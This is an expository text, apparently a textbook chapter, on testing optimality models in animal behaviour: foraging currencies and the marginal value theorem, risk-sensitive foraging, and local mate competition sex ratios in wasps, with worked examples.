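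### Why the gain curve has to be measured separately

A close match between prediction and behavior means little if the biologist used that behavior to choose the model's parameters. If the gain curve is 30t/(t + k) and travel takes T seconds, the best stay is the square root of kT. Suppose a biologist has not measured k and sees birds stay 12 seconds when travel takes 40. Setting k to 3.6 gives a predicted stay of exactly 12 seconds. If the birds had stayed 50 seconds, setting k to 62.5 would have fitted just as well. Because some value of k fits any single observed stay, the match is no evidence that birds maximize anything.

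The biologist could still test the model by changing the travel time. With k fixed at 3.6, a travel time of 90 seconds should produce a stay of 18 seconds, but the birds might stay for a different length of time. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem* separates the two procedures. One model predicts stays from the known rate at which patches run down and the measured travel time. Another lets the animal's perceived values differ from the true ones and fits them to the observed stays, with a penalty for straying too far from the true values. The second model is useful for describing what an animal might believe, but a good fit from it is weaker evidence than a good fit from the first.

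Watching animals feed undisturbed is also a poor way to measure the curve. They leave when they choose, so there are few data on what they would have gained by staying. If they stay longer in rich patches, the later part of the curve will come mostly from rich patches and look too high. Interrupting dung flies and programming a dispenser both avoid this, because the experimenter controls how much the animal can have gained by each moment. Measuring the curve a second way also helps. Parker and Simmons (1991), in *A model of constant random sperm displacement during mating*, estimated the rate of sperm transfer from the build-up of sperm in virgin females, and got the same rate as from the share of eggs that males fertilized in previously mated females.

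Even independent measurements may not be precise enough, because the prediction depends on the curve's slope as well as its height. Over the first 40 seconds, the curve 23.7(1 − e^(−0.1t)) never differs from the earlier example by more than 0.8 units, which would be hard to detect in real feeding data. The two curves give best stays of 19 and 20 seconds when travel takes 40 seconds, but 25 and 30 seconds when it takes 90. *Gain curves in depletable food patches*, a study of starlings, describes five ways of searching a patch that would change when a bird should leave, yet are almost impossible to tell apart from gain curves alone. The study instead examined how the rate at which birds found food at a given moment depended on how much food remained and how much there had been at the start.

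### What the animal has to know

*Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* lists the forager's knowledge of how profitable a patch is among the theorem's assumptions. The forager must also know the average rate for the habitat, because that rate determines when it should leave.

An animal that doesn't know its average rate could learn it without working out T or the gain curve, by comparing its current rate with its past average. Suppose the animal in the example starts by leaving after 10 seconds, which earns it 0.30 units per second. If it then leaves whenever its current rate falls to 0.30, it will stay 21.6 seconds and earn 0.333. Using 0.333 as its new average, it will stay 20.0 seconds, which is the optimum.

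Learning takes time, though, so the animal will make predictable mistakes after a change. A bird that moves from a habitat with 40-second trips to one with 90-second trips will at first leave after 20 seconds instead of 30, because it still expects the old average. An observer who measured the bird too soon would think the theorem had failed. Cuthill and colleagues kept their starlings on the final schedule for 12 to 14 days and analyzed only the last six.

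Their main experiment tested how much past experience the birds used. Kacelnik had kept the travel time constant within each session, so a bird that remembered only its last trip would have behaved like one that knew the average. Cuthill and colleagues randomly made each trip either 5 or 60 flights long. A bird maximizing its rate should ignore the length of the trip it has just made, because the next is equally likely to be long or short. But the starlings took roughly 0.8 more items after a long trip than after a short one, and earlier trips had no detectable effect.

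Treating the last trip as typical is a mistake in that environment, but perhaps a small one. Suppose trips in the earlier example take 40 or 90 seconds at random. A bird that always stays 25.5 seconds, the best stay for the average trip, gets 0.238 units per second. A bird that treats its last trip as typical stays 20 or 30 seconds and gets 0.236. Tracking the last trip helps when long trips tend to come in runs and conditions can change while the bird is feeding, since a bird that keeps feeding after a long trip may find that the next is shorter. When Cuthill and colleagues compared the two strategies numerically over a wide range of conditions, some tracking did better overall than relying on the average. Their starlings also changed their behavior less than they would have had they treated the last trip as typical, which would make sense if they were combining the last trip with a longer-term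 estimate.

Animals may also use simpler rules. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) mentions leaving after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or after a certain period without finding food. In the mixed habitat described earlier, a bird that left every patch after 20 seconds would stay too long in the poor ones and not long enough in the rich ones. A bird that left after about 4 seconds without finding a one-unit item would come close to the optimum in both. It would not need to recognize the kind of patch, because it would reach a 4-second gap sooner in a poor one. But 4 seconds is the right wait only for that habitat. If the patches were further apart, the average rate would be lower and the bird should wait longer, so it would still have to learn something about the habitat as a whole.

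## Choosing what the animal is supposed to maximize

The marginal value theorem predicts when an animal should leave a food patch only once the biologist has decided that the animal should maximize its rate of energy gain. That decision is a guess about fitness, and biologists rarely check it by measuring fitness. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) describes an experiment that came closer than most, in which Mayack and Naug fed honeybees different amounts, starved them for 6 or 24 hours, and counted the survivors. Survival is only part of a worker bee's fitness, because she contributes to later generations mainly by helping her colony grow.

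If every option has a predictable result, a currency only has to rank the best option first, and it doesn't have to be proportional to fitness. A starling that brings home twice as many worms per hour won't raise twice as many chicks. But if more worms always mean healthier chicks, a model that maximizes worms per hour will predict the same behavior as one that maximizes fitness. The two models can predict different behavior when the options also differ in something else that affects fitness, such as the danger from hawks.

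### Gross rate, net rate and efficiency

Even a biologist who is sure that energy is what matters has several currencies to choose from. One is the net rate from the prey-choice model. The gross rate is calculated the same way but ignores the energy the animal spends. Efficiency is the net gain divided by the energy spent, which leaves out time.

Suppose a bird can look for food in three ways:

| Way of searching | Gain per minute | Cost per minute | Net rate | Efficiency |
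|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Slow flight | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Fast flight | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

A bird that maximizes its gross rate should fly fast, one that maximizes its net rate should fly slowly, and one that maximizes efficiency should walk.

Which currency makes sense depends on what the animal is short of. If the bird has 60 minutes to feed and can use as much energy as it likes, its net gain is 60 times its net rate. Slow flight then brings in 420 units and walking only 210. But if the bird can use only 30 units before it is exhausted, its net gain is 30 times its efficiency. Walking still brings in 210 units, while slow flight uses up the 30 units in 10 minutes and brings in only 70 units.

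### How much nectar a honeybee carries home

A worker honeybee carries nectar to the hive in her crop, but she often flies home with it partly empty, even when the flowers she is leaving have plenty of nectar. Diminishing returns at the flowers can't explain this, because she could keep collecting nectar there at the same rate.

Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, suspected that honeybees return with partly filled crops because carrying nectar uses energy. They trained 12 marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 meters from the hive. Each flower held a microliter of sugar solution, containing about 10 joules of energy, and they refilled it after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower, which averaged between about 4 and 50 seconds, depending on the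 bee. Each bee made eight trips, and the researchers analyzed the last four.

They timed the bees' journeys, flower visits and stays in the hive, and took figures for the energy used in flying and resting from earlier work. They assumed that each extra milligram of nectar raised the energy used in flight by about 1 percent. Then they calculated the best number of flowers to visit under each currency. With 20 seconds of flight between flowers, a bee that maximized her net rate should visit 55, which fills the crop, while a bee that maximized efficiency should go home after 19.

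The energy a bee uses on successive flowers, calculated from the paper's figures, shows why the currencies predict different stopping points. She uses about 0.74 joules on the second flower, mostly to fly to it. She uses 0.92 joules on the 20th and 1.27 on the 55th, because she is carrying more. Efficiency is highest when the average energy used per flower is lowest. At first, each extra flower lowers that average by spreading the energy used on the journey over more nectar. After 19 flowers the average is just under 0.92 joules, and the 20th would raise it slightly, so a bee maximizing efficiency should stop at 19. But even the 55th flower gives her a net 8.8 joules in 32 seconds, or 0.27 joules per second. That is better than her average for the whole trip, so a bee maximizing her net rate should keep going until she is full.

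The bees' loads were close to those predicted by efficiency, with no significant difference, and far smaller than those predicted by net rate. The result held when the researchers doubled or halved the assumed metabolic costs. Leaving out the time spent in the hive brought the net-rate prediction closer to the data, but efficiency still fit better. However, for every 10 extra flowers that efficiency predicted, the bees visited only about 7 more.

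### Why a bee might save energy

Efficiency is a puzzling thing for a bee to maximize, because a bee that leaves after 19 flowers delivers energy to the hive about 19 percent more slowly than one that fills her crop. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that a worker can use only a limited amount of energy for flight in her lifetime. Her flight muscles deteriorate with use until she can no longer forage. If the number of workers a colony can produce in a season limits its growth, each worker should bring home as much energy as possible before she wears out.

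Suppose a bee can spend 1,000 joules on foraging in her lifetime. Using the figures above, she would bring the hive a net 9,960 joules by making 19-flower trips, against 8,710 if she always filled her crop. But the 19-flower trips would take about 14 hours of foraging instead of 10. If a predator is likely to catch her before her muscles fail, the colony could lose more from the extra hours than it gains from the smaller loads.

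*Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* challenged the model's assumption that heavier loads increase energy use. Bees carrying the same weight of nectar had higher metabolic rates when the food source delivered nectar faster, which suggests that motivation rather than weight raised their energy use. If weight had no effect, each extra flower would spread the energy spent on the journey over more nectar, so maximizing efficiency would also predict a full crop. Higginson and Gilbert (2004), however, cite other measurements in which load affected bees' energy use. They report that later work on foraging bees has usually taken efficiency as the currency, while still treating the rate of gain as important.

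The partial loads may have another purpose. Josué Núñez proposed that bees go home early to exchange information, since on a long trip they would miss news of better flowers found by other workers. If he is right, an energy model would fit only to the extent that saving energy and exchanging information happen to favor similar loads.

### When the best choice depends on reserves

In a model that maximizes a rate or an efficiency, a unit of energy is worth the same to a starving animal as to a fat one. In a state-dependent model, that value can vary, so the best action can depend on the animal's state, usually its energy reserves, and on how much time is left.

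Suppose a small bird in winter needs 6 units of energy by dusk to survive the night. Each time it feeds, it can take a sure 2 units or a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both options average 2 units, so a bird that maximized its average gain would have no preference between them.

We can find the best choices by starting at dusk, when the result is known, and working backward. Suppose the bird has one choice left. If it has 4 units, it should take the sure option, which brings it to 6 and keeps it alive, because the gamble would leave it at 4 half the time, too little to survive. If it has only 2 units, it should gamble, because the sure option would bring it only to 4, while the gamble gives it an even chance of reaching 6.

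Now suppose the bird has 2 units and two choices left. The sure option takes it to 4 with one choice left, and from there it is certain to survive. The gamble takes it to 6 half the time and leaves it at 2 the other half, where its chance of survival is one in two. Gambling therefore gives it a 75 percent chance of survival overall, so it should take the sure option.

| Reserves | One choice left: sure | One choice left: gamble | Two choices left: sure | Two choices left: gamble |
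|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is the bird's chance of surviving the night if it makes the best available choices afterward. With the same 2 units, the bird should take the risky option late in the day and the safe option earlier.

These calculations find what biologists call the animal's reproductive value, its expected future contribution to later generations given its present state. In this example, that value is the chance of surviving. At dusk it is a step function of energy reserves, zero below 6 units and constant above. Houston and Rosenström point out that it is a smooth curve earlier in the day, because an animal with low reserves still has time to find food. The shape of the curve determines whether a bird should prefer variable food. Where each extra unit of energy adds less value than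 the last, the bird loses more from a bad outcome than it gains from an equally large good one, so it should avoid variable food. It should seek variable food where each extra unit adds more than the last.

### The juncos and the energy budget rule

In 1981 David Stephens derived a general solution to the bird's problem, now known as the energy budget rule. An animal that expects to have enough energy by nightfall should choose the steadier of two foods with the same average yield, and one that expects to fall short should choose the more variable. Biologists call the first preference risk-averse and the second risk-prone, using "risk" to mean variability rather than danger.

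Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam had already seen this pattern in an experiment published in 1980. They gave seven yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds, a choice between two feeding stations. One always gave the same number of millet seeds, while the other gave a variable number with the same average. The experimenters changed how long the birds had gone without food and how long they waited between trials, so that the birds were on course either to meet their energy needs or to fall short. The birds preferred the constant station when they were meeting their needs and the variable one when they were not. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, found the same switch in a related species. When intake just balanced the day's energy needs, those birds either preferred the constant reward or showed no preference.

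*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) explains a flaw in these early experiments. To keep each bird's intake on target, the experimenters made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The variable station varied the delay as well as the amount, and animals respond to the two differently. In studies that varied only the delay to food, animals almost always preferred the variable option, whatever their energy budget. Caraco and his colleagues avoided this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature of the room. Yellow-eyed juncos could choose four seeds every time or an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the constant option at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

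The wider record is much less favorable. Kacelnik and Bateson found 19 studies that varied the amount of food and also changed the animals' energy budgets. Fourteen showed some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight showed a complete switch in preference. They suspected the true failure rate was higher, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. Houston and Rosenström cite a later review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch.

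Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, argue that many of these failures should not count against the rule. Stephens's model treats reserves at dusk as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the bird needs R units, its chance of survival is Φ((μ − R)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the bird needs 30 units and the variable food gives a standard deviation of 2. A bird that expects to finish with 31 has a 69 percent chance of surviving on the variable food and is certain to survive on the constant one. A bird that expects 36 has a 99.9 percent chance on the variable food. Selection on that bird's choice would be very weak because the choice has almost no effect on survival, so it is weak evidence about whether the rule is right.

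Lim and colleagues also note that experiments with negative results have tended to use larger species, which are in less danger of starving overnight. This is a reasonable defense, but it limits the rule to small animals close to starvation. The defense also needs an independent estimate of how close each animal was to starving. Otherwise, a critic could fairly suspect that researchers called an animal safe only after it failed to switch.

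The preferences could also be a byproduct of memory. In scalar utility theory, an animal remembers amounts with an error proportional to their size, and chooses by comparing one remembered amount from each option. Suppose a bird chooses between a sure 4 seeds and an even chance of 1 or 7, and its errors have a standard deviation of 40 percent, a value estimated for starlings. It will almost always remember a 1 as less than a 4, but its memory of a 7 is so imprecise that it will also remember a 7 as less than a 4 about 18 percent of the time. The bird therefore chooses the variable option only about 43 percent of the time, even though both options average 4 seeds. The same errors make it prefer variable delays, because it chooses the option with the shorter remembered delay.

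Scalar utility theory accounts for the most common pattern in the data, but it gives no reason for preferences to change with hunger. Houston and Rosenström also list many studies in which animals, including rats, pigeons and macaques, preferred a 50/50 gamble on amounts to getting the average for certain. Scalar utility theory can't produce that preference. They see problems with the energy budget rule too. Under that rule, a bird that gambles because it is behind, and loses, is now further behind and should gamble again. Rats and monkeys often return to a gamble after winning, and researchers have also seen monkeys leave it after losing, which the rule never predicts.

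### Putting food and danger on one scale

A feeding animal may also get eaten, and there is no obvious way to subtract a chance of death from a number of seeds. Spurrett quotes a 1986 paper by John McNamara and Alasdair Houston on the need for a "common currency" in which to compare the costs and benefits of different actions. They solved this by converting everything into reproductive value.

Suppose the bird that needs 6 units by dusk can now get a sure 2 units by feeding safely under cover, or a sure 4 by feeding in the open, where it has a 10 percent chance of being killed by a hawk each time. If it has 4 units and one choice left, it should feed under cover, because that guarantees survival and the open gives it only a 90 percent chance. If it has 2 units and one choice left, it should feed in the open, because it would certainly starve under cover. If it has 2 units and two choices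 left, it should feed under cover both times, because that gets it to 6 safely.

In general, let V(x) be the reproductive value of an animal with reserves x. If an action brings in extra energy e but adds a probability m of being killed, its value is (1 − m)V(x + e). For small e and m, the action is worth taking when

eV′(x) > mV(x),

where V′(x) is the slope of V, or how much one more unit of energy is worth. A hungry animal usually has a steep V and less to lose by dying, so it should accept more danger for the same food. The animal's state therefore sets the exchange rate between food and danger, and no single rate would be right all day.

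The drawback of this generality is that the biologist has to know V, which means estimating the chances of starving, of being killed and of breeding later across the whole range of reserves. Lim and colleagues note that this makes the more realistic models of risk harder to test.

### Testing the currency itself

A biologist who chooses the currency after seeing the data can usually find one that fits, which is one source of the complaint that any behavior is optimal for something. The honeybee study is less open to this complaint because it measured the times, took the energy expenditure from other work, and found that efficiency predicted the loads over a wide range of conditions without any adjustment. But it also tested two currencies on the same 12 bees and kept the one that matched. The results are good evidence against net rate in that setting but weaker evidence for efficiency, because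 some third currency might have predicted similar loads.

To test whether bees maximize efficiency, the biologist has to choose that currency in advance and use it to predict something new. Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, studied how travel time affects crop filling. The first experiment had kept travel time nearly constant. New conditions are most useful where the candidate currencies' predictions differ most. When flowers are close together, net rate and efficiency both predict large loads, so finding large loads there would do little to distinguish them.

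The reason for the currency can be tested too. If bees save energy because flying wears them out, a worker made to carry a small weight on every trip should stop foraging after fewer trips. If she made just as many, the flight-budget explanation would be doubtful, even if efficiency predicted her loads well. The explanation also implies that bees should change currency when something else becomes scarce. Schmid-Hempel, Winston and Ydenberg (1993), in *Foraging of Individual Workers in Relation to Colony State*, argue that workers' behavior should fit the colony's condition, since the colony survives and reproduces as a unit. A colony about to run out of food can't wait for its workers to maximize what they collect over their lifetimes, so its workers should carry loads closer to those that maximize net rate.

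The same caution applies to state-dependent models. Researchers can use an animal's choices to fit a utility function, a curve that shows how much the animal seems to value each amount of food. Houston and Rosenström note that these curves have correctly predicted new choices by honeybees and monkeys. But a curve fitted to an animal's preferences can't explain why selection would favor them. To explain that, a biologist needs to estimate reproductive value from survival and breeding, without using the choices, and then check whether it matches the utility function.

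## Predicting behavior when the best choice depends on others

A starling at Kacelnik's mealworm dispenser gets the same food from a visit whatever other starlings do, so a biologist can calculate the value of each length of stay and find the best one. This doesn't work when animals compete, because the value of an option then depends on what the others choose. The best-studied case is a mother's choice between sons and daughters, where a son has more offspring on average when other mothers have few sons.

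### Why there is no best proportion of sons

*Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) begins with an argument from Ronald Fisher. Every animal has one father and one mother, so all the males in a population together leave as many young as all the females. If there is only one male for every two females, an average male leaves twice as many young as an average female. Mothers who tend to have sons then get more grandchildren, and their tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse when females are scarce, so the population settles at equal numbers.

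The best proportion of sons for a mother to have depends on the sex ratio of the population. She should have only sons if males are scarce and only daughters if females are scarce. When the sexes are equally common, every choice gives her the same number of grandchildren. A biologist therefore cannot calculate the best proportion without considering what other mothers do.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

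Biologists instead look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, no alternative can outcompete. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the term in 1973. To test a strategy, biologists imagine that almost every animal uses it. The strategy is stable if a rare animal using any alternative would do worse.

Sometimes an alternative strategy does equally well while it is rare, so it might become more common by chance. The original strategy is still stable if it does better than the alternative once the alternative has spread a little. Having equal numbers of sons and daughters meets this condition. When all mothers do this, a mother whose offspring are only a quarter sons does just as well. But if many mothers have only a quarter sons, males become scarce, and mothers who have equal numbers do better.

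In some cases only the population's overall mix is stable. By Fisher's argument, half of all young should be male, whether every mother has half sons or half the mothers have only sons and the rest only daughters. Hamilton describes some species of fungus gnat that come close to the second arrangement. Nearly all of a mother's young are of one sex, and the way this trait is inherited makes the two kinds of mother equally common. The population average alone would not distinguish these gnats from a species in which every mother has half sons. Biologists have also looked for a stable mix in other behavior, such as whether digger wasps dig a burrow or move into an existing one.

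### Hamilton's wasps

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton pointed out that in many small insects they don't. For example, several wasps may lay eggs in the same fly pupa. Their young mate with each other as soon as they emerge, then the daughters fly away to find new hosts while the sons stay behind. Brothers therefore compete with each other for mates, which biologists call local mate competition. A mother with many sons gains little from each extra one, because he mostly takes matings from his brothers.

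Suppose two mothers each lay 40 eggs in one host. Every daughter mates once and leaves. A mother's success is the number of her own daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. The table shows one mother's success for different numbers of sons.

| Her sons | Other mother has 4 sons | Other mother has 10 sons | Other mother has 20 sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.0 | 54.9 | 45.3 |
| 10 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
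| 20 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 40.0 |

Each mother scores 72 if both have 4 sons and 60 if both have 10. But if one mother switches from 4 to 10, her score rises to 77.1 and the other's falls to 54.9, so mothers who have 10 sons will become more common. Once both have 10, neither can gain by changing, since a mother who has 9 or 11 scores slightly less than 60.

Selection has left these mothers worse off than if they had all kept to 4 sons. As with sickle-cell inheritance, selection affects the outcome without producing the optimum. Abrams argues in *Adaptationism, Optimality Models, and Tests of Adaptive Scenarios* (2001) that this can happen in many situations where fitness depends on how common each trait is.

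The stable choice also differs from the one that beats the neighbor. A mother with 20 sons outscores a neighbor with 10, by 53.3 to 46.7. But when both mothers in a host have 10 sons, each scores 60, so the habit of having 20 will not spread.

### Deriving the stable proportion

Now let n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one patch. All but one have a proportion s of sons, and the remaining mother has a proportion x. Counting per egg laid by each mother, the patch contains x + (n − 1)s sons, which we can call S, and n − S daughters. The mother gets 1 − x from her own daughters. Her sons make up x/S of the males, so they mate with that share of the n − S females. Her score is

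W = (1 − x) + (x/S)(n − S) = 1 − 2x + nx/S.

To find her best x, differentiate W, remembering that S also contains x, and set the result to zero:

−2 + n(n − 1)s/S² = 0.

A proportion is stable if a mother can do no better than use it when everyone else does. We therefore set x equal to s, which makes S equal to ns. The condition becomes

(n − 1)/(ns) = 2, so s = (n − 1)/(2n).

W curves downward everywhere, so any other x gives a lower score.

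The formula needs a small correction for wasps, whose daughters develop from fertilized eggs and sons from unfertilized ones (haplodiploidy). If a mother has mated with her brother, her daughters receive some of the genes she shares with him as well as her own. Her sons have no father, so her relatedness to them doesn't depend on her mate. Daughters are therefore slightly more valuable to her, and she should have fewer sons. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived the stable sex ratios for both ordinary and haplodiploid inheritance. The haplodiploid result is the simple formula multiplied by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1).

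| Mothers in the patch | Simple formula | Haplodiploid formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Hamilton had simulated haplodiploid inheritance for two mothers on a computer and found a stable proportion between 0.205 and 0.215, but he didn't know why it was below 0.25. The corrected formula gives 0.214.

As the number of mothers grows, the stable proportion of sons approaches Fisher's one half. With a single mother it is zero, which in practice means she produces just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. In Hamilton's most extreme example, the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a typical brood of 14 has one male. He mates with his sisters inside their mother and usually dies before he is born.

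### Nasonia and the second mother

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, and its life fits Hamilton's assumptions well. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the males can't fly, and they stay close to where they emerged and compete for emerging females. The females typically mate once and then fly off to find new hosts.

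Hamilton already had some evidence from this species. The entomologist Wylie had found that 20 percent of the eggs were male in his control groups, and 59 percent when mothers met a host that another wasp had already used and that other wasps were walking on. Hamilton's formula predicts an increase, but never to more than half sons. Hamilton thought his simple model left out too much for a detailed comparison, and noted that Wylie's wasps were not fresh from the wild.

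John Werren tested a more exact prediction in 1980. When a second mother finds a host that already contains eggs, her best proportion of sons depends on how many eggs she lays compared with the first. We can calculate it with the same score as before, ignoring the haplodiploid correction. Suppose the first mother laid 4 sons and 36 daughters. A second mother who lays 40 eggs should have 9 sons, one who lays 20 should have 7, one who lays 10 should have 6, and one who lays 4 should have only sons. Four daughters would give her a score of 4, whereas four sons would make up half the males and mate with about half of the first mother's 36 daughters, for a score of 18. *Parasitoid Sex Ratios* also describes a second mother with a very small brood as doing best with all sons.

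Werren let females lay in hosts that another female had already used, and compared the proportion of sons in the second brood with the relative sizes of the two broods. As predicted, relatively small second broods were mostly sons, and the proportion of sons was lower in relatively larger ones, although biologists have disagreed about how closely his data fit the theoretical curve. This is a harder test than Wylie's, because a wasp that laid more sons whenever it noticed a competitor would have passed Wylie's test but would not necessarily match a curve based on relative brood size.

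### Fig wasps

Biologists can use fig wasps to test the formula in the wild and across many species. A mother crawls into a young fig and lays her eggs in the tiny flowers inside, and in many species she dies there. Her sons mate inside the fig and chew an exit for the females. Just before this happens, a researcher can open the fig and count the dead mothers, the sons and the daughters.

Edward Herre used this method to test another prediction. In species where a fig usually has only one mother, most females mate with their brothers. Daughters are then worth more, so mothers should have fewer sons even when they do share a fig. Herre's version of the haplodiploid formula predicts the proportion of sons from the number of mothers in the fig, with a correction for the number typical of the species. For a fig with two mothers, it predicts about 18 percent sons in a species that averages 1.16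 mothers per fig and 23 percent in one that averages 3.25. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to figs with few mothers.

*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical values of 10 percent sons with one mother, 25 percent with two and 40 percent with four. These roughly match the 0, 25 and 37.5 percent given by Hamilton's simple formula. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, made a closer comparison using 36 data sets on 25 species. The proportion of sons almost always rose with the number of mothers. It fell in only 2 of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, and in 1 of the 25 that included figs with three. But mothers tended to have fewer sons than Herre's formula predicts, with the average proportion 0.015 lower for two mothers and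 0.043 lower for three.

Herre, Machado and West (2001), in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios*, studied 15 species in natural populations. Their summary reports qualitative and "often quantitative agreement" between average sex ratios and the theory, but also deviations from the predicted optimum and variation among mothers in the same situation. Millstein, reviewing *Adaptationism and Optimality*, which includes their chapter, judges the same results less favorably, finding that they support the trend but seldom the exact values. Greeff and Kjellberg's figures partly support both descriptions. The average error of 0.015 is small, but the errors lean in one direction, which random error in the counts would not cause.

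Herre, Machado and West also found that, across species, average sex ratios were closest to the predictions, and mothers varied least, in the situations the wasps met most often. This makes sense if selection shaped the response. Suppose that having the wrong proportion of sons in a three-mother fig lowers a wasp's fitness by 2 percent. If half of all figs have three mothers, the average loss is 1 percent. If only one in a hundred does, the average loss is 0.02 percent, and selection against the mistake is fifty times weaker. A species that almost never meets three-mother figs may therefore respond badly to them for a long time.

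The finding helps answer their question of whether a misfit shows that the wasps are imperfect or that the model is. If the model were wrong about fig wasps in general, there would be no obvious reason for it to fail mainly in rare situations. However, rare situations also provide fewer figs to count, and averages from small samples are less accurate. Researchers have to account for this sampling error before attributing the whole pattern to selection.

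The rising trend has another possible explanation. Fig wasps usually lay most of their sons first and then mostly daughters. If several mothers crowd into a fig and run out of flowers, each will stop early, and the proportion of sons will rise even if no mother responds to the others. To test this, researchers cut off some females' egg-laying organs and put them into figs with a normal mother. In *Elisabethiella baijnathi*, the normal mother laid more sons, even though her companion laid no eggs. Experiments on *Blastophaga nipponica* with females made sterile by radiation gave the same result, so crowding can't be the whole explanation in these two species. In several others, the number of sons per mother stays about the same when a second mother arrives while the number of daughters falls, which is what crowding alone would produce.

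*Sclerodermus* wasps don't follow the trend. Several mothers share a host, yet their broods remain overwhelmingly female. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, suggest that some mothers in a group suppress the others' sons. The number of mothers competing through their sons would then be much smaller than the number sharing the host.

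### Why biologists favor sex ratios

Shuker, Pen and colleagues write that sex ratio theory offers "unparalleled opportunities" for testing how well evolutionary theory predicts behavior. One reason is that its currency is much closer to fitness than energy per minute is. Hamilton's score counts a mother's mated daughters and her sons' matings, which are her contribution to the next generation.

The trait is also easy to measure. Male and female fig wasps look very different, and Herre, Jandér and Machado (2008) point out that researchers can often count all of a mother's sons and daughters. The only other number the simple formula needs is how many mothers shared the patch, which leaves little room to adjust the model after seeing the data.

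Biologists can also estimate how much fitness an animal loses by departing from the optimum. Greeff and Newman (2010) found that mothers of one fig wasp species seemed to take account of both their own brood size and the other mother's. Those with large broods still had fewer sons than predicted, but this typically reduced their fitness by only about 1 percent.

Counting adults can still mislead, because the formula concerns the eggs a mother lays, and some of her young die before anyone counts them. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, about 23 percent of male larvae die, compared with less than 7 percent of females. If a mother laid 25 percent sons, only about 22 percent of her surviving young would be male, and she would seem to have laid too few sons. In a related species, females are more likely to die, so mothers would seem to have laid too many.

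The biologist Steven Orzack objected that many fig wasp studies compare the formula with the average for all figs with a given number of mothers, although under the theory each mother should produce the stable proportion. If half the mothers in two-mother figs laid 10 percent sons and half laid 40 percent, the average would be the predicted 25 percent even though no mother produced that proportion. Such inherited differences occur in *Nasonia*, where inbred strains produce different sex ratios under the same conditions. To find out whether fig wasps also differ in this way, researchers would have to raise families under controlled conditions and compare individual mothers.

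## Deciding whether the observations fit the prediction

Orzack's objection to the fig wasp studies is part of a wider argument about what it takes to show that a trait is optimal. Biologists often report that their data fit a model without saying how close the fit had to be. They may also conclude the same thing from a rough fit as from an exact one, although an exact fit can support a much stronger claim.

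### What each kind of fit supports

Orzack and Sober separate three claims that need different kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are that selection played some role in a trait's evolution, that it played an important role, and that it is enough to explain a trait that is locally optimal.

An optimality model most directly tests the strongest claim, because selection is the only evolutionary force in it. Orzack and Sober call such a model "censored" because it leaves out drift, mutation and genetic limits. If the model predicts only the direction correctly, something it leaves out may be keeping the trait from the optimum.

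Biologists call a match in direction a qualitative fit. A quantitative fit is a match with the model's numbers, within the error expected from a limited sample. The table gives the strongest claim that Orzack and Sober think each result can support.

| | Individuals measured, and all fit equally well | Individuals measured, and some fit better than others | Only the average measured |
|---|---|---|---|
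| Numbers match | Selection suffices and the trait is optimal | Selection was important | Selection was important |
| Only the direction matches | Selection was important | Selection was important | Selection was important |
| Neither matches | Selection may have played some role | Selection may have played some role | Selection may have played some role |

Suppose every wasp in a population lays 35 percent sons when the model predicts 25 percent. The model correctly predicts more daughters than sons, so Orzack and Sober would conclude that selection has pushed the sex ratio in the predicted direction, but not that the wasps are optimal.

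The middle row somewhat overstates the evidence. In some fig wasps, crowding alone could make the proportion of sons rise with the number of mothers, so a rising trend does not show that selection on the sex ratio was important unless crowding has been ruled out.

Many biologists never try to make the strongest claim. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) reports that they more often use a model only to represent the role of selection in producing a trait.

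### Setting the criterion in advance

Orzack and Sober's test has two parts. The first is to compare the model's numbers with the data, using a criterion chosen beforehand. They show why the criterion is needed with John Werren's results on *Nasonia* mothers that lay eggs in an already used host. In a 1983 book, Randy Thornhill and John Alcock wrote that these results met the predictions "with incredible precision". Two years later Robert Trivers also described a close fit, next to a plot that left out some of the points furthest from the curve. In 1986 Egbert Leigh saw a great deal of scatter around the prediction. These readings may be compatible, since a curve can run through the middle of widely scattered points. None of the writers had said how much scatter would count against the model.

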